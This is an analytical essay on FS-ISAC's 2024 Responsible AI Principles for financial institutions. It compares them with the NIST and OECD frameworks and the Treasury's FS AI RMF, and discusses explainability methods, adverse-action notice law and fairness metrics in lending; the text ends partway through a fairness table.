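# FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles for Financial Institutions

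## What FS-ISAC published, who wrote it and what standing it has

FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles* (2024) is a 15-page white paper on how banks, insurers, brokers and other financial firms should build, use and oversee artificial intelligence. FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is a not-for-profit membership body through which financial firms share information on cyber threats. The paper sets out six principles: security and resilience, explainability, privacy, fairness, reliability and accountability. The principles are voluntary. FS-ISAC cannot enforce them, and the paper provides no way to check whether firms follow them.

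### Why a cybersecurity body wrote on ethics

FS-ISAC was created in response to a US government directive but is not a government body. Presidential Decision Directive 63, signed in 1998, called on each sector of critical infrastructure to set up an organisation for sharing information about cyber threats and weaknesses. According to FS-ISAC, the financial sector set up its organisation in 1999. Its members now include banks, credit unions, insurers, broker-dealers and payment processors. *Generative AI, Trust, and the Financial Sector* (Ramkrishna, Tokarz and colleagues, 2025), a Columbia University student study made with FS-ISAC, reports that the organisation has more than 5,000 member institutions in 75 countries, that members fund it, and that it does not act for any government.

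FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes a "trust model" based on the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that shows how widely a document may be shared. *Responsible AI Principles* carries the white label, so anyone may read and share it.

FS-ISAC's *Financial Services and AI* (2024), an overview of the series to which the paper belongs, explains why an organisation with this job writes about biased mortgage decisions as well as more obvious subjects such as deepfakes and stolen data. AI can hurt a firm even without an attacker. A system trained on prejudiced data may produce hateful content and damage the firm's reputation, and staff may lose money by acting on a wrong output. The overview also connects ethics with security more directly, arguing that responsible use requires planning and thorough documentation, which both help a firm withstand a cyber incident. FS-ISAC's underlying concern is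 trust, which it treats as the thing the financial system most needs to keep.

*Responsible AI Principles for Financial Institutions* makes a business case for ethics. It presents customers mainly as people whose trust a firm might lose, and offers little argument that a bank owes applicants fair treatment regardless of any benefit to the bank. The link between documentation and recovery is the most convincing part, because it describes something a security team needs anyway.

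The paper's intended readership is a little unclear. The executive summary is addressed to the "financial services cyber community", but the paper's row in the overview's table of audiences lists executive leadership, legal, human resources, customer service, software engineering, data privacy and information technology. The row omits cybersecurity, as well as internal audit and the teams that manage the risk of quantitative models, although many banks had such teams long before 2024.

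### The release of February 2024 and the people behind it

On 15 February 2024 FS-ISAC (2024) released six white papers by its AI Risk Working Group, which draws on AI and cybersecurity specialists at member firms. Three deal with cybersecurity. One classifies attacks on AI systems and the controls against them, another covers the use of AI in cyber defence, and the third covers the threats that AI creates. The other three, which deal with policy, are *Responsible AI Principles*, a workbook for assessing vendors of generative AI, and a guide to writing a staff policy on the use of outside generative AI tools.

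The release went too far, at least for the principles, in calling the papers the "first of their kind" for the financial industry. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had issued principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in its financial sector in 2018, and FS-ISAC's *Charting the Course of AI Risk* (2025) lists them. Mike Silverman, then FS-ISAC's vice president of strategy and innovation, was more modest, telling Insurance Journal that the group had compiled its members' practices and experience and drawn on other papers. The principles draw on sources including the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023.

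The paper lists eight contributors. Benjamin Dynkin of Wells Fargo chaired the group. The others are Lincoln Guy of Bank of Hope, Lisa Matthews of Ally Financial, Daniel Paula of MUFG Bank, Daniel Sorek of Goldman Sachs, Kapil Pruthi of the pension and investment firm TIAA-CREF, Brad Allison of the insurer Aflac, and Silverman. Seven of the eight work for firms that the principles address, and none is listed from a supervisor, consumer organisation or university. The paper carries a disclaimer that the contributors' views are not necessarily those of their employers, and it does not commit Goldman Sachs or Wells Fargo to anything.

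### How the paper is built

Each principle opens with a short rationale. A "Proposed Approach" then lists measures, mostly as instructions, such as to conduct a risk assessment, document the process or monitor for drift. Every principle except privacy also has boxes that pair a problem with a suggested solution, with sixteen pairs in all. The chapter on accountability adds three scenarios in which a firm should act openly, such as when a chatbot has begun to give inaccurate answers.

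Some of the solutions are more substantial than others. The contributors advise a firm to keep copies of validated data, models and configurations so that it can restore the system if training data is corrupted. They suggest a web feedback form to address a poor customer experience. For privacy, the paper provides a table on the early phases of system development and a checklist from ISC2, a professional association for cybersecurity, instead of problem boxes. It gives accountability nearly four pages and ten groups of measures, far more than any other principle.

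Reduced to a sentence each, the principles come to this:

1. Security and resilience: a firm protects its AI systems and their data against attack and misuse, and prepares to recover when something goes wrong.
2. Explainability: people who use an AI system, or who have to live with its decisions, can get an accurate and understandable account of how it reaches them.
3. Privacy: a firm designs privacy controls before it builds or buys a system, and keeps personal data out unless the system needs it.
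4. Fairness: a firm looks for harmful bias in data, models and results, measures it and corrects it.
5. Reliability: a firm tests whether a system does what the firm intends, against thresholds set beforehand, and goes on checking once the system is in use.
6. Accountability: identifiable people, from senior leaders to users, answer for each system, and the firm keeps records that let others examine what they did.

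The executive summary refers to "five principles" but lists six. The table of contents and the series overview also list six, and no two principles are counted as one elsewhere in the text, so "five" looks like an editing error. Readers can take references to FS-ISAC's "five principles" to mean the same six.

The principles overlap. Transparent algorithms and bias reduction appear among the measures for security and resilience, though explainability and fairness have their own chapters later. Monitoring appears under both security and reliability, and documentation under almost every principle. This does no harm in a text meant to guide judgement, but a firm that tried to turn the paper into a checklist would first have to remove many duplicates.

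### Some terms

The contributors write of "models", "algorithms" and "AI systems" without defining any of them, though they advise firms to record their own "shared definitions". The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026 with two other US bank regulators. The guidance uses "model" more strictly, for a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. This includes a credit score fitted to past loans, but not a spreadsheet that adds up balances or software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

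Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank uses it for a purpose it was not designed for. Validation means checking whether a model is sound, whether it performs as intended for its use, and what its limits are. A bank would normally do this before it first relies on the model.

Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Agentic AI takes actions, such as starting a payment, rather than only producing output for a person. SR 26-2 excludes both from its scope. The FS-ISAC paper covers generative AI, and its examples include chatbots and advertising images. It does not mention agentic AI by name, but it refers to systems with "no or limited human input" in the chapter on reliability.

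### A voluntary text among rules and guidance

The paper carries no penalty, certification or required audit, though parts of it are worded as rules. The contributors write that controls against data poisoning (the manipulation of training data to corrupt a model) "must be in place" and that AI "should never violate the privacy of others". They suggest that firms "consider" an external audit, which leaves the decision and the choice of auditor to the firm. They also let each firm define acceptable levels of bias and data quality, so an auditor would have no common standard for passing or failing firms. Ramkrishna and colleagues mention a voluntary certification for AI vendors and in-house tools, but only as an idea whose feasibility future research might examine.

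Law differs from FS-ISAC's principles because a firm that breaks it can face penalties. The difference is less clear for supervisory guidance, which tells banks what their supervisors expect and which practices they consider appropriate. When it adopted a rule on such guidance, the Federal Reserve (2021) explained that guidance lacks the force of law and that the agencies do not take enforcement action based on it. SR 26-2 goes further and says that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism".

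The guidance carries more weight in practice than a white paper from an industry body because regulators stand behind it, though on paper the two might seem about equally optional. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the regulators reserve the right to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that arise from poor management of model risk. Supervisors also examine banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). FS-ISAC has no examiners, and a bank would not break a rule or fall short of a supervisor's expectations merely by never reading *Responsible AI Principles*.

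Some of what the paper recommends is already required by law. In the privacy chapter, the contributors remind firms of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US federal law that covers customers' financial information, and the California Consumer Privacy Act. Firms subject to these laws must obey them whether or not they agree with the principle. A firm can also make a principle binding on itself by copying it into its internal policy, so that its own auditors can test compliance. This is probably the most realistic way for the paper to gain any force.

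### What has happened to the paper since

In February 2024 FS-ISAC expected to revise its work. According to the overview of the series, the working group would "continue to update and expand" on its topics, and Silverman told Insurance Journal that he expected updates as the technology changed. In the press release, Dynkin called the six papers "point-in-time guidance". According to the introduction to the principles, however, the contributors designed them to remain a basis for decisions "even as technology changes over time".

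There appears to be no public sign of a revised edition as of December 2026, though a revision for members only is conceivable given how FS-ISAC works. The working group has turned to new subjects. In January 2025 FS-ISAC (2025) published eight steps for managing financial data with generative AI. *Charting the Course of AI Risk* followed in March 2025. It describes how certainty about an AI project fades from phase to phase and ends with eight questions for a firm's leaders, including whether the firm can detect AI tools that staff use without approval. It neither replaces nor amends the six principles. By 2026 FS-ISAC's *Frontier AI* page put guidance on the most advanced models first.

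The paper has not been updated, and two of the documents it cites are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, with SR 26-2 (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

It is easier to find evidence that the paper has circulated than evidence that anyone has used it. In September 2025 Health-ISAC, the equivalent body for the health sector, offered its members the six papers from 2024 and a later one on roles and responsibilities. The American Hospital Association (AHA) posted the notice as *H-ISAC TLP White FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025). The notice gave "situational awareness" as the purpose, which falls well short of recommending that members adopt the papers.

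American Banker's February 2026 article *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* mentioned FS-ISAC's work on responsible AI in one sentence, as earlier guidance. The article was about the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), which adapts the NIST AI RMF to finance through 230 control objectives, each a specific result that a firm's procedures should achieve. FS-ISAC belongs to the industry council that helped lead the work on the framework.

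Nobody seems to have published a count of the firms that follow the six principles, or compared their results with those of other firms. An outsider would struggle to do either, since FS-ISAC does not release members' names without their permission. The Columbia study comes closest, with interviews of consumers and executives in the United States and Asia-Pacific, but its stated aims concern trust in generative AI and firms' strategies for it, not use of the principles. The most telling indirect evidence is in FS-ISAC's own *Charting the Course of AI Risk*, released thirteen months after the principles, which gave the sector's "lack of universally accepted AI risk and control frameworks" as one reason why firms might be slow to adopt generative AI.

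## How the six principles compare with the NIST framework and the OECD principles

*Responsible AI Principles for Financial Institutions* takes its six headings almost word for word from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which covers organisations in every sector. Part 1 of the framework describes what makes an AI system trustworthy, and Part 2 describes the work an organisation does to get and keep such a system. The FS-ISAC paper follows Part 1 but leaves out the structure of Part 2. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 that overlap heavily with both texts, though the FS-ISAC paper does not cite them.

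### Seven characteristics, six headings

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the online version of the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table compares them with the FS-ISAC headings and the 2024 wording of the five "values-based" OECD AI Principles.

| NIST AI RMF (2023) | FS-ISAC paper (February 2024) | OECD AI Principles (revised May 2024) |
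|---|---|---|
| Safe | I. Safe, secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
| Secure and resilient | I. Safe, secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
| Explainable and interpretable | II. Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced | III. Privacy-enhanced | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
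| Fair, with harmful bias managed | IV. Fairness with harmful bias managed | Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy |
| Valid and reliable | V. Valid and reliable | Robustness, security and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | VI. Accountability and transparency | Accountability; transparency and explainability |
| (none) | (none) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

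FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles has six principles because it puts "safe" and "secure and resilient" under one heading. This may be a misreading of NIST's list, which reads "safe, secure and resilient". Only the separate sections that follow the list show that "safe" is its own item.

FS-ISAC also borrows some of NIST's wording. NIST lists "adversarial examples", data poisoning, and the theft of models, "training data, or other intellectual property through AI system endpoints" as common security concerns. The FS-ISAC paper uses the same phrase in its list of threats that firms must control, but replaces "adversarial examples" with prompt injection (hostile instructions slipped into a chatbot's input).

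Merging safety and security has a drawback, because they are different things. For NIST, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". A secure system keeps its data and functions confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorized access. Suppose a bank's fraud filter wrongly freezes the account that receives a family's wages, and the rent payment bounces. The family has lost the use of its money, but the security team has nothing to report because nobody has attacked the bank and no data has leaked.

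Under the merged heading, FS-ISAC lists eleven measures, some of which, such as risk assessment and scenario testing, would serve safety as well as security. The chapter's specific advice, though, is mostly about attack. Its problem boxes cover chatbots that leak data, corrupted training data and staff who ignore the principles. NIST's safety advice includes being able to shut a system down, modify it or have a person step in when it doesn't behave as its owners expect. The FS-ISAC chapter includes "rapid response mechanisms" and recovery plans, but doesn't mention shutting a system down. A firm that used only this first chapter would be better prepared for intruders than for its own mistakes. Some of what is missing appears later, such as the advice under reliability to consider unintended outputs.

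NIST also treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics on its list, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in other ways. It treats accountability and transparency as relevant to all the rest. The FS-ISAC paper lists reliability fifth and puts all six principles on the same level.

A larger omission is that the FS-ISAC paper barely discusses conflicts between its principles. Apart from a remark about balancing transparency with "need to know" access, it is written as if a firm could have all six at once. NIST warns that techniques for protecting privacy can reduce accuracy where data is sparse, and so affect fairness. For example, if a credit union has only a few dozen past loans to recent immigrants, masking those records to protect the borrowers could make its predictions less accurate for that group. NIST leaves such choices to the firm, but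 says the firm should make them openly and be able to justify them.

### The four functions

Part 2 of the NIST framework divides AI risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers the policies, roles and culture that apply to all of an organisation's AI. *Map* means working out a particular system's purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing for those risks and tracking them. *Manage* means deciding how to respond to them and what resources to use.

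The mortgage example in the FS-ISAC paper shows what NIST's functions would add. A bank has trained a system on decades of lending decisions, some of them unfair, and the system now steers loan officers towards more unfair decisions. The paper's remedy is mostly measurement: use bias detection and mitigation, test the data with fairness metrics and review the system regularly. A bank following NIST's functions would first settle who may approve a lending model and how large a gap in approval rates it will tolerate. It would then look at where the model will operate, and might discover that its old records contain hardly any applicants from a district where it once closed its branches. It would test the model after that, and someone with the authority to do so would decide whether to retrain, restrict or drop it.

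The FS-ISAC paper has material for each of these steps, with roles, impact assessments and response plans under accountability, and metrics under fairness. But it doesn't put the steps in order or set a point at which somebody must decide whether a system goes ahead. NIST makes everyone involved jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool. The FS-ISAC paper discusses whether a system needs personal data, but not whether the firm needs the system.

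The four functions are not prescriptive either. NIST describes its companion Playbook of suggested actions as "neither a checklist nor set of steps". The framework also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, much as the FS-ISAC paper lets each firm define acceptable bias.

### A wrong number and a pending revision

The FS-ISAC paper's reference list gives the correct title and month for the NIST framework but wrongly labels it a draft and numbers it SP 1270, so readers who look it up may find the wrong document. SP 1270 is *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST publication on bias alone. The framework is NIST AI 100-1, and the January 2023 version was final.

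That version is still current, but in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has since put a notice above the online text saying that a revision is in progress, and its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a similar notice. No revised text appears to be public as of December 2026. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still links to the framework under its old name.

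In the meantime, NIST has published a generative AI profile for the framework, in July 2024, and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which includes finance, in April 2026. Neither document changes the seven characteristics, but the revision might, because NIST's current account of fairness begins with "concerns for equality and equity", the kind of language the Action Plan targets. The fourth heading in the FS-ISAC paper comes directly from that characteristic.

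### The OECD principles

The OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence dates from May 2019, and its members revised it in May 2024. Its five values-based principles address everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: they should pursue outcomes that are good for people and the planet, such as lower inequality and a protected environment.
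2. Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: they should uphold these throughout a system's life and provide for human oversight.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those whom it harms should be able to understand and challenge the result.
4. Robustness, security and safety: a system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire it if it threatens undue harm.
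5. Accountability: organisations and individuals answer for a system according to their roles, and keep its data and decisions traceable.

The OECD revised its principles three months after the FS-ISAC paper, so the contributors can only have seen the 2019 version. In that version, the heading of the second principle was "human-centred values and fairness" and did not mention privacy. The 2024 revision also added a provision on overriding and retiring AI systems, whereas the FS-ISAC chapter on safety has no provision for switching systems off. Under the 2024 text, AI actors should also address misinformation. A year later, the White House told NIST to remove that word from its framework.

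The FS-ISAC and OECD texts converge, but nothing shows that FS-ISAC's contributors borrowed from the OECD. Their reference list has nine works, none from the OECD: the NIST AI RMF, the 2023 executive order, the 2011 guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, a book of case studies in AI ethics, a speech by the then acting head of the OCC, an article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, and training courses from Microsoft and Google. Three numbered notes support anecdotes about chatbots and image generators, but the contributors do not link the nine works to particular passages, so a reader can trace a principle to its source only by comparing the wording. The OECD is still indirectly linked to the paper, because NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's.

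The FS-ISAC paper has no counterpart to the OECD's principle of inclusive growth. A bank could satisfy all six principles with a credit model that is accurate, secure and even-handed among its applicants, without asking whether the model helps people who seldom apply because they have no credit history. Much of the paper's guidance would apply to a chatbot that replaces call-centre staff, but none of it addresses the staff who lose their jobs. The paper touches on human rights only in half a sentence, which advises aligning AI with "societal values", and it does not mention democracy. The contributors had access to UNESCO's recommendation, which deals at length with human rights and the environment, so the narrower scope seems deliberate.

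The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research, support an inclusive "ecosystem" for AI, shape policy that enables its responsible use, prepare workers for changes in the labour market, and cooperate internationally. A paper for private firms can reasonably leave these out.

The FS-ISAC paper is much closer to the work of a financial firm. The OECD's accountability principle makes people answerable for AI "based on their roles", with little further detail. The FS-ISAC paper lists the roles, from data scientists and project managers to compliance officers and public relations staff. It calls for decisions to be reviewed at local, regional and global level, so that nobody has to argue the same hard case twice. Its examples include a trader who cannot justify an algorithm's trades to a client and a bank that cannot explain to a customer why it blocked a payment.

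### Whether principles like these can be tested

The standard objection to lists of AI principles applies to all three texts. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argues in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that words such as "fairness" and "privacy" are broad enough for people with incompatible views to sign the same list, so agreement on principles can hide disagreement about what to do. Medicine also works from a handful of broad principles, but according to Mittelstadt it has supports that AI development lacks: a shared aim and duties to the patient, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

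Finance is better placed than AI development in general to uphold principles, because banks answer to supervisors and courts, and investment advisers in many countries owe duties to their clients. A lender, though, usually owes no such duty to a loan applicant. The obvious gap is in methods for turning principles into practices that an auditor can check. The Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit coalition of financial firms and trade associations with its own framework to promote, made a similar point to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It wrote that firms need a way to turn "high-level principles into daily operational control objectives".

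"Responsible AI Principles for Financial Institutions" does not discuss Mittelstadt, but its introduction can be read as a reply. It argues that because the field changes so fast, "simple directives are unlikely to serve AI practitioners" as well as agreed principles do. A rule about today's chatbots may be useless in three years, but a principle can still guide decisions about systems that don't exist yet.

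### The same list in 230 pieces

The FS AI RMF is a good test of both positions because its makers started from the same NIST list and developed it in more detail. The US Treasury released it on 19 February 2026, according to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). The Treasury explained in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that the work was done through a group combining a committee of financial regulators with the industry's coordinating council. American Banker reported that the committee and the council credited the Cyber Risk Institute as a co-author. More than 100 financial firms and other bodies took part, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells help in applying it.

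A firm starts with a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. At the *initial* stage, the firm does not use AI in critical functions or business decisions. At the *minimal* stage, it uses AI for non-critical tasks that involve neither customers nor sensitive data. At the *evolving* stage, AI drives some outcomes, but not critical decisions. At the *embedded* stage, AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data in critical parts of the business. The stage determines how many control objectives apply, from 21 at the initial stage to all 230 at the embedded stage.

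The objectives follow NIST's four functions, with 81 under govern, 47 under map, 59 under measure and 43 under manage. Each also falls under one of NIST's characteristics of trustworthy AI, so a firm can look up what "privacy-enhanced" involves in practice. A reference guide gives sample controls and examples of evidence for each objective, and is more than 400 pages long according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. KPMG cautions that such evidence does not guarantee that a firm will satisfy a regulator or auditor.

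The framework is voluntary, like the FS-ISAC paper. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* emphasizes practical implementation "rather than prescriptive requirements". The law firm ZwillGen nevertheless expects the framework to become a reference in examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations.

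**Vendors.** FS-ISAC's *Responsible AI Principles for Financial Institutions* calls for contracts to set out vendors' "roles, responsibilities, and accountability" for ethical AI practices. Under control objective Manage 3.1.5, as the law firm Taft summarises it in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), a firm monitors the AI risks of third-party resources, including contracts and compliance with them. Suppose a bank buys a chatbot in January, and in June the vendor replaces its language model without telling anyone. In December, an auditor using the FS-ISAC paper would find the contract's clause on responsibility and probably be satisfied. An auditor using Manage 3.1.5 would ask who had checked on the vendor since January and what they had found, and the bank would fail if it could not produce a record.

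The control objective is easier to test, but the summary doesn't cover what the contract should require. A bank could diligently monitor a vendor's compliance with a contract that requires very little. Another objective, Govern 6.1.1, covers security, privacy and contracting practices in the choice of vendors, but the idea that a vendor shares responsibility for *ethical* conduct is clearer in the FS-ISAC paper.

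**Consent.** FS-ISAC tells firms to obtain users' consent before including information about specific individuals in "customer-facing AI systems". Under Measure 2.10.3, as Taft summarizes it, a firm sets up procedures for tracking and managing consent and handling people's requests about their data. Suppose a customer agrees in March that a budgeting assistant may use her transaction history, then changes her mind in September. The bank has followed the FS-ISAC instruction because it obtained her consent, and the instruction does not cover withdrawal. The privacy checklist reproduced in the FS-ISAC paper helps somewhat, since it limits data to its original purpose and calls for its destruction afterwards. Under Measure 2.10.3, an auditor can look for records of the March consent and the September request, and for proof that somebody acted on the request.

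Yet a bank could keep a perfect log of consents from customers who ticked a box without reading the terms. The log would show that the bank has a procedure, but not whether those customers really agreed. The FS AI RMF therefore addresses the part of Mittelstadt's objection that concerns method, though at ten months old it is too new to count as proven. It does much less to resolve the underlying disagreement over what counts as consent or fair treatment.

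Another weakness is that firms choose their own stage, and so partly determine how demanding the test is. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* describes the questionnaire as subjective and notes that people in the same organisation may answer it differently. FTI advises firms in doubt to choose the more mature stage. A firm that chooses the initial stage faces 21 objectives, but a stricter colleague's answers might have placed it at a stage with many more.

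The contributors' claim that principles outlast detail has held up fairly well so far. US regulators rescinded SR 11-7, which KPMG lists among the texts that inform the FS AI RMF, two months after the framework came out. The framework's 230 objectives are also based on a version of the NIST AI RMF that NIST is now rewriting, so the Cyber Risk Institute will have to check them against the new text. FS-ISAC would probably have to review only its fairness heading. However, the principles are durable partly because instructions such as respecting privacy commit a firm to so little.

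## Explainability, fairness and privacy in decisions about customers

Customers usually face questions of explainability, fairness and privacy when a bank turns them down. The FS-ISAC paper gives short cases of this kind, including a blocked payment, a rejected loan and a biased mortgage model. These cases are a harder test of the principles than the general advice, because the firm has to decide what to tell the customer, what counts as fair treatment and which data it may look at.

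### What an explanation has to explain

FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles says that AI decisions should be understandable to users, consumers, developers and "watch groups", and that firms should offer comprehensible explanations and review them frequently for accuracy. But the chapter does not clearly separate transparency, interpretability and explanation, and firms need to distinguish them. Transparency means disclosing that the bank uses an AI system, what it is for and what data it takes in. Interpretability means that a person can follow the system's steps from input to output. An explanation gives the reasons one customer got a particular result. (Usage varies, and NIST reserves "interpretability" for what an output means to its user.) A bank could be very transparent, publishing every line of a model with a million parameters, and still not know why the model refused a particular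 customer.

When a fraud system stops a payment, FS-ISAC recommends the equivalent of an audit trail, which logs the data points considered and the fraud rules applied. This is most useful for the systems that are already easiest to explain. If a system stops a $4,000 payment to a new payee at 3 a.m. because a written rule holds any night-time payment above $3,000 to a new payee, the log contains the explanation. If a trained model stops the same payment after giving it a fraud score of 0.93, the log can record the amount, hour, payee and score, but there is no rule to record.

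The bank must also decide how much of the log to share. An auditor can see all of it, but telling a customer about the $3,000 limit carries a risk, because the customer may be a thief who will try $2,900 next time. FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles mentions "need to know" access in its privacy chapter but does not apply it to explanations.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The techniques the contributors recommend include feature importance analysis, which estimates how much each input contributed to a result. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case. Another, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs with a formula from game theory. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues against relying on such methods when a decision matters and for using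 interpretable models from the start. The contributors include her article in their reference list but do not discuss its conflict with their recommendation.

Rudin argues that an explanation of this kind is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. The imitation cannot match the original everywhere, because then the firm could simply use the imitation instead. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is wrong. The explanation can also be wrong when the two models agree on the result, since a lender's model might refuse someone because of her debts while the imitation refuses her because of her postcode.

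Rudin then argues that firms seldom need to take this risk. On structured data with meaningful variables, such as credit records, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones once the data is properly prepared. In 2018 Rudin's group entered an interpretable model of credit risk in a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, and its accuracy was close to that of the black-box models.

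Defenders of explanation methods can reasonably reply that some methods do not build an imitation of the model. For models made of decision trees, SHAP can calculate each input's contribution from the model itself, and these contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and a chosen average. The claim about accuracy is also weaker for fraud detection, where a model may process long sequences of transactions, than for a loan application with thirty fields.

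Evidence since 2019 is mixed on whether explanation methods are reliable. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built deliberately biased models, one of them on German credit data, that appeared unbiased on the artificial cases the explanation methods generate, so the methods often failed to show the bias. Such deception requires a dishonest lender, but Satyapriya Krishna, Tessa Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that even without deception, popular methods often give different answers about which features matter most to the same prediction. However, researchers at FinRegLab, a research organisation, and Stanford studied consumer lending and found that some tools could reliably identify the features behind a refusal, even for complex models, though the tools differed in quality.

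Rudin's argument seems stronger for loan decisions. The data suits simple models, and a wrong explanation may lead an applicant to fix the wrong problem. A lender that wants to use a black-box model should at least show how much accuracy it adds. The case for simple models is less clear in fraud detection, where a phone call can often undo a mistaken block within minutes.

### The rejected loan and the duty to give reasons

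In another of the paper's cases, a credit union customer is angry that an AI model rejected a loan application. The contributors suggest that a firm "consider informing customers" that it used AI. They add that the firm "can" explain the decision and let the customer ask a human to reconsider it.

US law already requires some of this of lenders. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses a consumer must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation as saying that citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

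The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces the regulation for most lenders. It requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that will puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that her residence was too short. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

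Even a simple scorecard can produce more than one correct set of reasons for a decision. The CFPB lets lenders compare an applicant's points with the average for either all applicants or those who just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 78.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Gap | Average of those who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 35 | −15 | 25 | −5 |
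| Existing debt | 30 | 40 | −10 | 42 | −12 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | −5 | 12 | −7 |
| Total | 55 | 85 | −30 | 79 | −24 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are payment history and debt when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and debt and length of residence when the comparison is with those who just passed. Both notices comply, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to change. For a scorecard that simply adds up points, SHAP with all applicants as its baseline would give the same result as measuring the gap from their average, so feature importance is not as new to lending as it sounds. In a complex model the factors interact and have no separate points, so the lender has to choose a method for dividing up the score. Rudin's objection becomes a legal problem if that method names the wrong factors, because the notice would then give the applicant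 the wrong reasons.

The CFPB explained how this duty applied to AI in two circulars, both of which it withdrew on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions that rest on complex algorithms. NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, summarised the bureau's position as that the duty applies equally to "black box" models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to pick a reason from its sample form if it did not accurately describe the real one.

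The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation of the duty but not the duty itself. The commentary requires accuracy and makes no exception for complicated models. A credit union that followed the FS-ISAC paper exactly could therefore "consider" an explanation, decide against giving one and break the law. But Regulation B does not require a lender to disclose that it used AI or to offer a human review. The paper goes further than US law on both points, and a human review would probably help the angry customer more than a list of four factors.

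### Fairness needs a measure

For fairness, FS-ISAC's Responsible AI Principles recommend representative data, regular audits, impact assessments and metrics that give "quantifiable insights into bias levels". They don't name a metric or set a threshold, which matters because the same model can be fair by one reasonable metric and unfair by another.

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group A would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 from group B would. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates are 80% and 50%, a ratio of 0.625. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and by that standard the perfect model looks biased. The bank could instead approve 65 people in each group, taking the creditworthy ones first.

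| | Perfect model, A | Perfect model, B | Equal approval, A | Equal approval, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 100 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Good applicants refused | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Approved applicants who default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of good applicants approved | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |

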